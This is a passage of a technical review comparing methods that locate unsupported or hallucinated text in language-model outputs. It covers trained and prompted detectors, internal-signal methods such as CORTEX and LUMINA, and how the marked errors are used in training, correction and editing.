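| Qwen3-4B | supervised | 58.7 | 57.5 | 59.9 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | supervised | 58.9 | 64.9 | 54.0 |
| SOPO-4B | reinforcement learning with a teacher | 63.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 |

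*SOPO* recalculated the figures for RL4HS, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o3 as pooled scores, using the published results for each task. Su and colleagues had averaged the three tasks' scores with equal weight and tested on 875 of the 900 question-answering responses. Pooling raised RL4HS-7B from 55.9 to 56.9 and GPT-5 from 42.2 to 42.9, and left RL4HS-14B at 58.3. *SOPO* did not rerun these models, so the GPT-5 score still depends on Su and colleagues' prompt. GPT-5 and o3 are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

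Ordinary supervised training accounts for most of the improvement, taking Qwen3-4B from 43.6 to 58.7, about three quarters of the way to SOPO's 63.3. SOPO's F1 for whole responses is 84.8, compared with 84.7 for the supervised model. The extra training thus helped the model mark errors in the right places but hardly changed how well it judges whether a response contains an error.

No detector is best on all three tasks. LettuceDetect-Large is a tenth of SOPO's size but scores slightly higher on question answering, at 64.4 against 63.9. On summaries it scores only 44.6, compared with 55.7 for SOPO and 57.6 for RL4HS-14B.

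### What low precision means

GPT-5 has the highest recall of the detectors in the table but the lowest precision. Dividing its recall by its precision shows that it marks about 2.3 times as much text as the annotators did. The extra text could be supported statements, errors that the annotators missed, or correct words around a real error.

Long marks probably explain much of the low precision. Huang and Lane found that GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 74.9% of the human marks in their benchmark. When its mark was longer than the human one, it was longer by an average of 23 words. A mark that covers a ten-word error and 23 other words finds the error, but its precision is only about 30%.

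But span boundaries can't explain wrong verdicts on whole responses. Kovács and Recski list earlier results for GPT-4-turbo, which flagged all of the faulty data-to-text responses, but only 64.3% of the responses it flagged were faulty. A detector that flagged every response would have about the same precision. GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and some of its apparent false alarms may have been real errors because the comparison uses the original labels, but it clearly wasn't separating good responses from bad ones.

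Missed errors matter too, as the re-annotated versions of RAGTruth show. Yu and colleagues tested LettuceDetect and their own detector, RT4CHART, on both versions. RT4CHART uses GPT-4o mini to split an output into claims, check each claim against parts of the source and then against the whole source, and trace unsupported claims back to the output.

| Labels | Detector | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
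|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | LettuceDetect | 91.2 | 13.5 | 23.5 |
| RAGTruth++ | RT4CHART | 50.8 | 33.6 | 40.4 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | LettuceDetect | 72.7 | 29.4 | 41.9 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | RT4CHART | 39.9 | 58.6 | 47.5 |

With the new labels, RT4CHART, which uses a prompted model, beats the trained detector LettuceDetect on both sets. LettuceDetect's high precision and low recall suggest that it learned to skip errors that the original annotators had left unmarked. RT4CHART's precision is still low, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its often marking whole sentences. The result on RAGTruth++ is the stronger evidence because they did not make those labels. They did not test GPT-5 on either set, so it is unknown how much its precision would rise.

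*LEMON* checked a sample of the spans that a prompted Qwen2.5-32B marked, and a clear majority were real errors. The model was most reliable on invented facts and contradictions of the business records.

Trained detectors also have an advantage because they learn the annotators' habits. RAGTruth has special rules for empty fields and true additions, which the prompts in *SOPO* do not explain. Other habits are unwritten. For example, the restaurant description with the catering services also mentions "a cozy atmosphere", although the record lists the place as classy and casual, and one reviewer complained of a musty smell indoors. Su and colleagues discuss only the catering as an error. A strict detector might reasonably mark both claims, but it would lose precision if the annotators had accepted the vague praise.

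If part of the trained detectors' lead comes from such habits, the lead should shrink on other datasets. Huang and Lane's results for summaries fit this prediction. FaithBench contains summaries from ten language models, labeled by a different group of annotators.

| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | 0.835 | 0.323 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | 0.695 | 0.307 |
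| GPT-5-mini with a prompt | 0.541 | 0.387 |

All three scores fall, partly because FaithBench contains more unsupported text and Huang and Lane's scoring rewards detectors for leaving correct outputs unmarked. But the order reverses, and GPT-5-mini goes from last to first. Huang and Lane also found that the Llama 2 detector marked about the same share of words as in its training data, regardless of which summaries it checked.

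The RAGTruth scores therefore overstate how much better trained detectors are at recognising unsupported text. A team that wants marks in RAGTruth's style should train on RAGTruth. For other kinds of text, a prompted reasoning model may well be the better choice, although the spans it marks will probably need shortening.

### Code, tool output and documents

Prompted models did much worse on code. *Beyond Document Grounding*, from July 2026, tests detectors on outputs based on software repositories, developer tool results, research papers, README files and Wikipedia pages. Its dataset has 74,285 new examples, half of which contain an error, and also includes RAGTruth and PsiloQA.

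Support is harder to define for code than for prose. A bug fix consists partly of new lines, which by definition are not in the repository. The detector has to judge whether these lines do what the user requested and whether the functions they call exist. *Beyond Document Grounding* distinguishes three kinds of error:

- **Contradiction:** a wrong value, field or condition.
- **Unsupported addition:** behaviour that nobody requested.
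- **Fabricated reference:** a method, attribute or other name that does not exist.

The code examples come from SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports and the fixes programmers wrote for them. Each fix serves as the correct answer. The language model Gemma 4 31B proposes a small change to introduce an error, giving the original text and its replacement. A program makes the change and records its exact position. In `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, for example, only `set_active_device` counts as the error, because the rest of the call is correct.

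The program rejects a change if the original text occurs more than once, if the replacement is too long, or if an invented name already appears in the source. About half of the attempted changes to code fail such checks. The researchers also add the definitions of functions that a correct answer uses but the repository excerpt lacks, because without them no detector could distinguish a real function from an invented one.

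They reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set with the help of a language model, removed 23 and tightened the boundaries of 235 marked spans. The other new sources had only automatic checks.

The table shows span-F1 for two detectors trained on this data and for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a general prompt.

| Outputs based on | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B | Token classifier, 307 million parameters | gpt-oss-120b, prompted |
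|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.602 | 0.508 | 0.177 |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.588 | 0.331 |
| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.579 | 0.602 |
| README files | 0.866 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia | 0.817 | 0.708 | 0.658 |

The fine-tuned language model beats the token classifier in every comparison. But it is also larger and can process 32,768 tokens at once, while the classifier's training examples had at most 8,192. The gap therefore doesn't show that quoting phrases is a better design than classifying tokens. On RAGTruth, the fine-tuned model scores 0.574, slightly below LettuceDetect-Large, which has a fifth as many parameters.

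LettuceDetect-Large scores only 0.17 on code. The best prompted model, Nemotron-3-Ultra with 550 billion parameters, scores 0.22 with a prompt written for code. It finds 59% of the unsupported characters, but its precision is 13%. In most of the cases the researchers describe, prompted models marked correct new lines as fabricated because the repository did not contain them. Missed annotations are unlikely to explain the low precision, because the original answers are working fixes and the researchers reviewed the test set.

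Four detectors that judge whole answers had the same problem, with F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.67 on the code examples. MiniCheck scored highest, but its recall was 100% and its precision 50%, so it was probably flagging every answer.

The gap between 0.60 and 0.22 is likely larger than it would be on real mistakes. The same language model inserted the errors in the training and test sets, so the fine-tuned detector could learn to recognize that model's changes. The errors are also small by design, which lowers the scores of prompted models that tend to mark long passages. The researchers caution that most of their labels come from inserted errors and that the benchmark does not measure how common errors are in practice.

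### Translations

In machine translation, the source is in another language, so a detector can't rely on shared words and has to compare meanings across languages. Annotators of translations often also mark clumsy or ungrammatical wording, which has nothing to do with support. Huang and Lane's benchmark contains 479 translations from older systems, in which 13.6% of the words are unsupported. GPT-5-mini did best, with a span-level F1 of 0.435, followed by FAVA with 0.411 and the Llama 2 detector trained on RAGTruth with 0.398. The detectors trained on English text came surprisingly close, possibly because Huang and Lane say a detector's source may be text in the target language. If that means a correct translation, the detectors only had to compare two texts in the same language, and these scores are weak evidence of how well they can check a translation against a foreign original.

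## Influence of the source against support by the source

The detectors described so far compare the text of the output with the text of the source. Other methods look inside a language model for signs that the source influenced each word. They assume, as *CORTEX* states directly, that supported words should depend more on the documents than unsupported words do.

The source can influence a word without supporting it, or support a word it did not influence. Influence is about how the generator produced the word, while support is a relation between the source and the generated text. Words with little influence from the source are still plausibly more likely to be unsupported, because a generator that does not use its source has to get its words from somewhere else, such as its training data or the text it has already written.

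### Where the premise fails

One simple measure of influence is how much more probable the source makes a word. A language model estimates the word's probability given the preceding output, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. The probabilities in the table are invented. In the last row, the source is "The Eiffel Tower in Paris closed on Monday", and the output repeats it.

| Output | Word | With source | Without source | Ratio | Supported |
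|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | architect (as the one who sued) | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 100 | no |
| B | damages | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | no |
| Eiffel Tower | Paris | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | yes |

B fits the premise. Once the output has the museum suing and winning, "damages" is an obvious next word with or without the source.

A does not fit because its error lies in who sued whom, which can't be seen from the source's influence on each word. The source strongly influences both "architect" and "museum", since a model would have little reason to mention either without it. The source also supports "Paris", but the model would probably have written that word anyway. A detector that flagged low ratios would therefore accept "architect" and flag "Paris".

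The premise therefore suits extrinsic errors better than intrinsic ones. Real detectors use more information than this ratio, so they may do better on A than the example suggests.

### Reading the answer with and without the documents

*CORTEX*, from June 2026, compares a model's internal vectors instead of its probabilities. It doesn't need access to the generator, because a separate open model with 7 or 8 billion parameters reads the finished answer. The method has five steps:

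1. The open model reads the question, the documents and the answer. It then reads the question and the answer without the documents.
2. For each token of the answer, CORTEX takes the final-layer vector from both readings and subtracts the second from the first.
3. It corrects for influence that arrives indirectly. If an answer states a fact from the documents and then reasons from it, the later words may show little direct change. CORTEX adds up the differences for the earlier answer tokens, weighted by how much attention the current token pays to each, and subtracts this sum from the token's own difference.
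4. A small neural network, trained on answers with marked errors, turns the two results into a score between 0 and 1.
5. Smoothing adjusts each score to fit its neighbours.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to:

```
d(i)     = h(i, with documents) − h(i, without documents)
c(i)     = d(i) − Σ attention(i, j) · d(j)    for all earlier answer tokens j
score(i) = network( d(i) ; c(i) )
```

The network receives the direction of each change as well as its size. The documents might change the vector for "architect" differently when the architect has the wrong role, and the network could learn to recognise the difference. *CORTEX* has no results by type of error, so it is unknown whether the network does this.

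The smoothing step assumes that neighbouring tokens have the same label with probability 0.993. It then computes each token's probability of being unsupported, taking into account all possible label sequences. This removes isolated false alarms, but it can also remove short errors. An error in the middle of an answer requires two label changes, which the assumption makes about 20,000 times less likely than no change. Suppose "won" and "damages" were two tokens between clearly supported words, each with a score of 0.9. Their combined odds of being unsupported would be only 81 to 1, and smoothing would lower both scores below 0.01. An error of five such tokens would remain after smoothing. *CORTEX* also notes that smoothing can merge separate errors into one long span.

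The main test used the question-answering part of RAGTruth. The table gives average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. A random ranking would score about 0.05, the share of unsupported tokens. SAPLMA and RAGLens are earlier methods that use the open model's internal vectors from a single reading, with the documents in the prompt.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B |
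|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.389 | 0.418 | 0.403 |
| SAPLMA, smoothed | 0.491 | 0.508 | 0.497 |
| RAGLens | 0.427 | 0.458 | 0.424 |
| RAGLens, smoothed | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.526 |
| CORTEX without smoothing | 0.518 | 0.534 | 0.486 |
| CORTEX | 0.569 | 0.594 | 0.547 |

The headline comparison is between smoothed CORTEX and unsmoothed RAGLens, a lead of 0.12 to 0.14. When both use smoothing, the lead shrinks to between 0.02 and 0.09. On a second dataset, HalluRAG, smoothed RAGLens beats CORTEX with two of the three open models. (HalluRAG labels whole sentences, so it is a weaker test of localisation.)

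A better test of the premise is a reduced version of CORTEX that uses only the differences from step 2. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.473, compared with 0.418 for SAPLMA, which gives the same kind of network vectors from only one reading. So comparing the two readings seems to add some information, though the two methods may also take their vectors from different layers.

In one answer, CORTEX flagged advice that was reasonable but did not appear in the retrieved passages. Flagging such advice would suit a customer service system that must keep to approved documents, but not necessarily a general assistant.

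### Attention as a sign of influence

Attention weights are a more direct record of what a model draws on. For each token, every attention head distributes a total weight of one over the tokens so far. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, calculated how much of this attention goes to the source:

```
lookback ratio = S / (S + O)
S = average weight per source token
O = average weight per output token written so far
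```

If an attention head gives 100 source tokens a total weight of 0.6 and 20 output tokens a total weight of 0.4, the average weight is 0.006 per source token (S) and 0.02 per output token (O), so the ratio S/(S + O) is 0.23. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios. A linear classifier averages them over a stretch of text and predicts whether the source supports it.

Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on Llama 2's own outputs, in which GPT-4o had marked the errors. When they trained it on answers and tested it on summaries, it reached an AUC of 85.3% on stretches that were either entirely supported or entirely unsupported. But dividing the text this way requires knowing where the errors are. On ordinary windows of eight tokens, the AUC was only 66.1%. Training on summaries and testing on answers gave similar AUCs of 82.0% and 66.0%, respectively.

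The classifier gave some heads negative weights, meaning that less attention to the source from those heads was a sign of supported text. On summaries, the 100 heads with the most positive weights gave an AUC of 75.4% and the 100 with the most negative weights gave 74.4%, while the 100 with the largest weights of either sign gave 82.8%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the negative heads keep the output consistent with itself, which requires attention to earlier output.

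Researchers still build detectors on attention. *LEMON*, for example, aims to make them work on new language models without retraining.

Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, mark individual tokens. They use three features for every head:

- the average attention a token receives from later output tokens
- how evenly that attention is spread over the later tokens
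- how evenly the token spreads its own attention over earlier output

A small transformer converts these features into labels, and its last layer takes neighbouring labels into account. All three features describe attention within the output, so they do not measure attention to the source directly. They may still reflect it, because the source and the output share a fixed total of attention weight.

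The table below gives token-level F1 scores on RAGTruth, with attention from Llama 3 8B. The second row is the same model after fine-tuning to mark errors by comparing the texts. Ogasa and Arase tried several variants of their method, and the table shows the one with unadjusted attention weights.

| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention features | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
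| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |
| Lookback Lens, eight-token windows | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Lookback Lens almost never marked a token as unsupported, probably because so few tokens are. The other two methods performed similarly, so attention patterns can locate errors about as well as a fine-tuned model of this size.

Ogasa and Arase also report recall for RAGTruth's error types, which is the nearest thing to a test of the premise on different errors.

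| Task | Detector | Evident conflict | Evident baseless information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | attention features | 4.0% | 74.4% |
| Question answering | fine-tuned model | 7.8% | 63.8% |
| Data-to-text | attention features | 64.7% | 50.5% |
| Data-to-text | fine-tuned model | 43.7% | 51.6% |
| Summaries | attention features | 16.4% | 46.5% |
| Summaries | fine-tuned model | 18.6% | 43.7% |

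In answers and summaries, attention features find far more baseless information than conflicts, as the premise would predict. But the fine-tuned model has the same weakness, so the cause may be the data. The answers, for instance, contain few conflicts to train on. In data-to-text writing, the attention features are better at finding conflicts.

Evident conflicts include both swaps such as A and errors that bring in new material. No study of these methods appears to report results for swaps separately. Researchers could test these methods on swaps alone with the role swaps that Qiu and colleagues made by editing meaning graphs.

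### Source against stored knowledge

Two further methods try to measure the influence of both the source and what the model learned in training. They flag text when the influence of training is large compared with that of the source. Both methods score each token, but their published tests cover only verdicts on whole responses, which use the average token score.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, build on earlier findings about the parts of a transformer. Some attention heads copy information from earlier text, while the feed-forward layers store much of the model's knowledge. ReDeEP computes two scores for each token:

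- **Source score:** For each of the chosen copying heads, it takes the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention and averages their final-layer vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the vector of the current token.
- **Knowledge score:** It decodes the model's prediction just before and just after a feed-forward layer. The score is the distance between the two predictions, and so measures how much the layer changed them.

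The error score is a weighted sum of the knowledge scores minus a weighted sum of the source scores. On RAGTruth responses from three Llama models, its AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

The source score handles "Paris" better than the probability ratio does. It measures similarity to the source, so a word the model could predict without the source can still score high if the source contains it. Sun and colleagues found that when Llama 2 7B had already learned the right answer, its source scores were higher and its knowledge scores lower than in responses with errors. Similarity doesn't help with A, because "architect" in the output closely resembles "architect" in the source.

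They also found that errors arise more often because the model loses information after the heads attend to it than because the heads overlook the relevant passage. If so, a method that uses only attention will miss many errors. To test whether these parts of the model affect correctness, they disturbed the copying heads and strengthened the feed-forward layers. Both changes lowered the probability of correct responses more than the same changes to other parts of the model did. This shows that the heads and layers affect whether the model produces correct text, but not that such disturbances cause the errors found in practice.

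*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) does not require choosing particular heads and layers. It replaces the documents with unrelated ones and measures how much the model's prediction of the next word changes. The measure takes meaning into account, so a shift from "museum" to "gallery" counts for less than a shift to "Tuesday". To estimate how much the model relies on stored knowledge, *LUMINA* measures how late in the model's layers the final prediction emerges, assuming that a later prediction draws more on such knowledge. The error score gives both measures equal weight.

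In A, LUMINA's formulas can make the wrong word look better supported than the right one. At the first noun, the source score depends only on the predictions after "The", so it is the same whether the generator wrote "museum" or "architect". The knowledge score, however, is multiplied by the chosen word's probability divided by the probability of the likeliest word. If the model gave "museum" 0.90 and "architect" 0.05, the knowledge score for "architect", the wrong word, would be one eighteenth of the score for "museum", and a lower score indicates better support. Later words could still raise the score of the sentence.

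The table gives the AUC for whole responses in RAGTruth.

| Generator | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.806 | 0.857 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.762 | 0.769 |

On HalluRAG, LUMINA scored 0.92 to 0.99. However, the published precision and recall figures imply that each generator had only 79 test responses, of which 10 to 20 contained an error, and that the 0.99 score was based on a set with only ten faulty responses.

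Yeh and colleagues checked that their scores behave as measures of influence should. For example, the source score was higher when the model had documents than when it had none, and higher for summaries than for answers. These checks don't test support, and the method's mistakes show that the source can influence text without supporting it. GPT-5 attributed 64% of a sample of 50 missed errors to summaries that contradicted the source but had low error scores because most of their text came from it. Averaging the token scores over a long summary must be part of the reason.

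GPT-5 attributed 24% of 50 false alarms to poor documents. In these cases, the generator had nothing useful in its prompt, so it declined to answer or relied on its own knowledge. Another 32% were apparently due to wrong labels, including errors that the human annotators had missed.

Influence can also help find evidence instead of deciding the verdict. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, trace each part of an output back to the earlier passages that contributed most to it. They observed that unsupported parts draw more on the generator's own earlier text. Their detector also uses a small language model to judge whether each part agrees with the passages that influenced it. This could work well for A, since tracing the names would lead to the right sentence in the source, and the comparison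 could then expose the swap. However, the parts are whole lines of the output, and the method reduces their labels to one verdict on the response.

### SIRIN's comparison

*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of detector, probes and judges. Probes are small classifiers trained on the internal vectors of a frozen model, here Qwen3-4B. Judges are language models and encoders that assess the text itself and mark the unsupported parts. The table gives results on the English part of PsiloQA, where GPT-4o marked the errors.

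| Detector | Trained for the task | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with learned pooling of the vectors | yes | 72.5 | 59.6 |
| Probe with decision trees | yes | 73.2 | 61.2 |
| Several probes combined, with lookback ratios | yes | 72.2 | 60.3 |
| ModernBERT-large | yes | 73.4 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge | yes | 74.8 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge | no | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | no | 72.4 | 59.6 |

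The F1 scores are so close partly because PsiloQA's answers contain so many errors. The untrained Qwen judge ranked characters no better than chance and had an average precision of 51.3%, which suggests that about half of all characters are unsupported. A detector that marked every character as unsupported would then have an F1 of about 68. IoU separates the detectors better, with the fine-tuned judge eight points ahead of the best probe.

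The untrained judge probably scored an F1 of zero because it had trouble with the required format, which was to put tags around the errors. Qwen3-4B did much better on RAGTruth in *SOPO*'s tests, where it only had to list the unsupported phrases. In Parchiev and colleagues' tests, it could also distinguish good from bad RAGTruth responses to some extent, with an AUC of 64% to 79%.

The probes do not test whether influence indicates support. They use Qwen3-4B's vectors, but other models wrote the answers. Those models were not given the passages, so the passages had no influence on any word. The probes' signal must therefore come from how Qwen3-4B processes a finished answer next to its source. This makes the probes a kind of text comparison too, in which a frozen model does most of the comparing. Adding lookback ratios, the only feature in the table designed to measure the source's influence,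 did not improve the results.

In the comparison, a small classifier trained on a frozen model, called a probe, performs fairly close to a model that is fine-tuned in full. Parchiev and colleagues recommend probes when labelled data are scarce and fine-tuned judges when there is plenty.

In another of their tests, the probes used vectors from the same model that wrote the text. Qwen3-4B answered questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, and the detectors judged whole answers. The best probe had an AUC of 78.4%, compared with 87.0% for the fine-tuned judge and 84.6% for GPT-5.4-mini without training. On RAGTruth, where the probes again used vectors from a model other than the generator, the fine-tuned judge led by 5.5 to 9.0 points, depending on the task. Using the generator's own vectors did not noticeably narrow the gap, although the datasets differ. Yeh and colleagues similarly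 found that LUMINA scores for responses from Llama 3 8B worked at least about as well when computed with Llama 2 7B as with Llama 3 8B itself.

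## What a located error is used for

Span-F1 counts all wrongly marked characters equally, but the harm a bad mark does depends on how it is used. Developers can exclude marked words from a model's training, a program can rewrite them, and an interface can highlight them for a reader. These uses differ in how exact the marks must be and in whether a false alarm does more harm than a miss.

### Leaving unsupported words out of training

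Summarisers learn to invent content partly from their training data. About three quarters of XSum's reference summaries are faulty, too many to discard. Goyal and Durrett kept the summaries but used their arc model, which they had trained on human marks, to drop individual words from the training objective:

```
L = Σ M(i) · log p( S(i) | D, S(1), …, S(i−1) )
```

D is the article and S(i) is the i-th word of the reference summary. M(i) is 0 if the detector flags that word and 1 otherwise. If every M(i) were 1, this would be the ordinary objective that training maximises. If B were a reference summary and the detector flagged its last two words, "won damages", the summariser would learn to write everything up to "and" but not those two words. The summariser still reads flagged words as context for later words, but it doesn't learn to produce them.

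The marks don't have to be exact to be useful for training. A false alarm wastes one good word out of a large dataset, while a miss trains the model to invent something, so high recall matters more than high precision. The detector found 83.9% of the wrong words in the test data, and 62.0% of the words it flagged were wrong. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because Goyal and Durrett picked the best checkpoint on the same test data. Systematic false alarms could do more damage than occasional ones. If a detector kept flagging synonyms, the summariser would train on fewer reworded phrases and might copy more.

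Goyal and Durrett compared three versions of the summariser BART, each trained on 50,000 examples from the same starting point. One was trained with loss truncation, an existing method for noisy data that leaves out the examples the model predicts worst.

| Training | Words flagged | Summaries flagged | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4 |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1 |
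| Flagged words left out | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5 |

The percentages of flagged words and summaries are partly circular, because the detector that flagged them had also chosen which words to leave out of training. Suppose it wrongly flagged most dates. The summariser would then write fewer dates, and the share of flagged words would fall even if the summaries were no more faithful.

The human ratings don't depend on the detector. For each of 50 articles, seven crowd workers judged each summary as factual or not, and the rating is the average percentage of "factual" votes. It rose by 9.1 points, so the method probably reduces errors. But the sample is small. If the ratings of individual summaries had a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference would have a standard error of about six points, or somewhat less because all three models summarised the same articles. More than half of the votes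 on the improved summaries were still "not factual".

### Rewarding a model for corrections

Leaving out a word doesn't teach a model what to write instead. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained the language model Gemma 3 12B to deal with its own doubtful statements. They used probes on the model's internal vectors both to find the statements and to reward the corrections:

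1. One probe finds spans that each contain a single checkable claim, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
2. If the probability is high, the model receives a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
3. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the response. The reward is this score multiplied by the original model's ratings of how readable and relevant the response is.

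The probes learned from labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned after looking up the claims on the web. The method therefore tests whether a claim is true more than whether a given source supports it. Training a model to stay faithful to a source would require probes that learned from labels based on comparing the text with that source.

Probes make this kind of training affordable. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini with web search.

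The error must be located more exactly than for masking, because the model has to respond to one particular claim. In testing, the probes caught 56% of all false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. With the best of 32 sampled responses, the model corrected 22% of the false claims caught and properly retracted another 36%. It therefore corrected or retracted about a third of all its false claims.

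Prasad and colleagues report a larger overall effect, a 58% reduction in false claims. Only 10 points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially, and another 13 came from correcting or retracting claims. The largest part, 35 points, came from inserting the corrections and retractions while the model was still writing, which reduced false claims in the rest of the answer. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims, so much of the benefit comes from finding errors during writing and doesn't require the new training.

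These results are also partly circular, since Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final answers, though Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand. They also ruled out that the 10 points came from the model making fewer claims, since it made 63.4 per answer after training and 63.6 before. With inserted corrections the number fell to 59.1, so a little of the 58% may come from making fewer claims.

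### Editing at the marked place

An editing program must mark the right words and replace them correctly. FAVA, the detector that Mishra and colleagues trained on errors inserted by language models, retrieves five Wikipedia passages and reproduces the text with tags around the words to delete and the words to insert. The table shows how FAVA and two prompted models changed the FActScore of biographies by three generators.

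| Editor | ChatGPT's biographies | Alpaca 13B's | Alpaca 7B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 62.7 | 43.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 2 with retrieval | 58.7 | 48.6 | 32.2 |
| FAVA | 70.0 | 51.8 | 43.2 |

FAVA improved all three sets of biographies, while both prompted editors made ChatGPT's worse. Mishra and colleagues found that ChatGPT, as an editor, reported too many contradictions and subjective statements. Such false alarms do the most harm to accurate text, because it has more correct statements to spoil. An editor can raise FActScore, the share of supported claims, by either deleting false claims or correcting them, so FAVA's gains don't show how often its replacements were right.

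*GenAudit* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) checks a text against a given document, which is closer to error localisation. Its model, a fine-tuned Flan-UL2, takes the document and one sentence of the text at a time. It lists the document sentences that serve as evidence and writes a revised version of the text sentence. A word-by-word comparison of the two versions then shows which words the model treats as unsupported. The interface shows these words in red and the suggested replacements in green, and a person can accept or reject each edit.

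Annotators reviewed the suggested edits to summaries that eight language models wrote of news articles, medical conversations and Reddit posts. They accepted 78% of the suggested replacements. Krishna and colleagues also used the annotators' corrections to test other editors.

| Editor | Recall | Precision | Words deleted | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Flan-UL2 | 40.4% | 95.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
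| GPT-4 with four examples | 40.7% | 28.5% | 5.7% | 8.8% |
| FAVA | 14.2% | 31.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

About 40 in every 1,000 summary words were wrong. Flan-UL2 removed 17 words per 1,000, of which 16 were wrong. GPT-4 also removed 16 wrong words, but it removed 41 correct ones too and added 88 new words, any of which could introduce another error. The comparison favours Flan-UL2, because the annotators started from its suggestions and may have accepted some edits they would not have made themselves, but the gap in precision is too large for this bias to explain much of it.

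A wrongly flagged synonym leads to a needless edit. If a detector flagged "took" and "to court" in C, an editor might change the sentence to "The museum sued the architect over the leaking roof". Both sentences are correct, but a reviewer still has to check the change. Deleting the flagged words instead would damage the sentence. If no person reviews the edits, high precision matters most, because a false alarm can make the text worse, while a missed error leaves it unchanged.

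Editing also requires marking every word that needs to change. In A, where the museum and the architect are swapped, an editor that replaced only "architect" would produce "The museum sued the museum over the leaking roof". Marking half of a swap would be enough to warn a reader, but not to repair the sentence.

When a person reviews each edit, more false alarms may be worth accepting. Krishna and colleagues therefore added a way to suggest more edits. Wherever the model assigns a low probability to the next word of its revision, the program has the model try its second choice and keeps the resulting change. This raised recall from about 40% to 60%, but lowered precision from 95% to 40%. Per 1,000 words, the reviewer would see about eight more real errors and 35 more false alarms.

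### Highlights for readers

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether their suggestions help people find errors. Four people checked 96 summaries of news articles, with three minutes for each, and had the tool's help for half of them. They found 62.2% of the wrong words without help and 79.4% with it, a significant difference (p < 0.02). This is good evidence that marks based on a source can help, but the conditions were favourable. The four were the best of 23 candidates, they knew they were looking for errors, and a language model had inserted extra errors into the summaries. They also saw evidence and suggested edits, so the gain isn't due to the highlights alone.

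A mark's exact boundaries probably matter less to a reader than whether it is in the right place. GPT-5-mini entirely missed a quarter of the human marks in Huang and Lane's benchmark. GPT-5.4 reviewed those missed marks and judged that 64% of them were annotator mistakes. If GPT-5.4 was right, GPT-5-mini had pointed to nearly 90% of the real errors, though its marks often had the wrong length.

Even perfect error highlights may not help editors much. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 42 professional editors correct machine translations with different kinds of error highlights. Human and automatic highlights differed only modestly in their effects. Whether highlights helped depended critically on the type of text, the language and the editor's speed.

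Most other studies highlight what the generator is unsure of, which is a different signal from a lack of support in a source. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026) randomly assigned 192 people to four groups of 48. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from fixed GPT-4o mini answers, four right and four wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or the answer with its least probable words in darker red.

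| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often (odds ratio 1.62). Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong, so the benefit and the harm cancelled out. No display changed accuracy significantly. The study made many comparisons, so the increase in agreement could be due to chance.

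People who saw scores for each step followed links on 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty information (odds ratio 0.42), and they also searched the web less. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. The displays differed in design and in how Villavicencio and colleagues computed the uncertainty, so the size of the marked unit may not explain why their effects differed.

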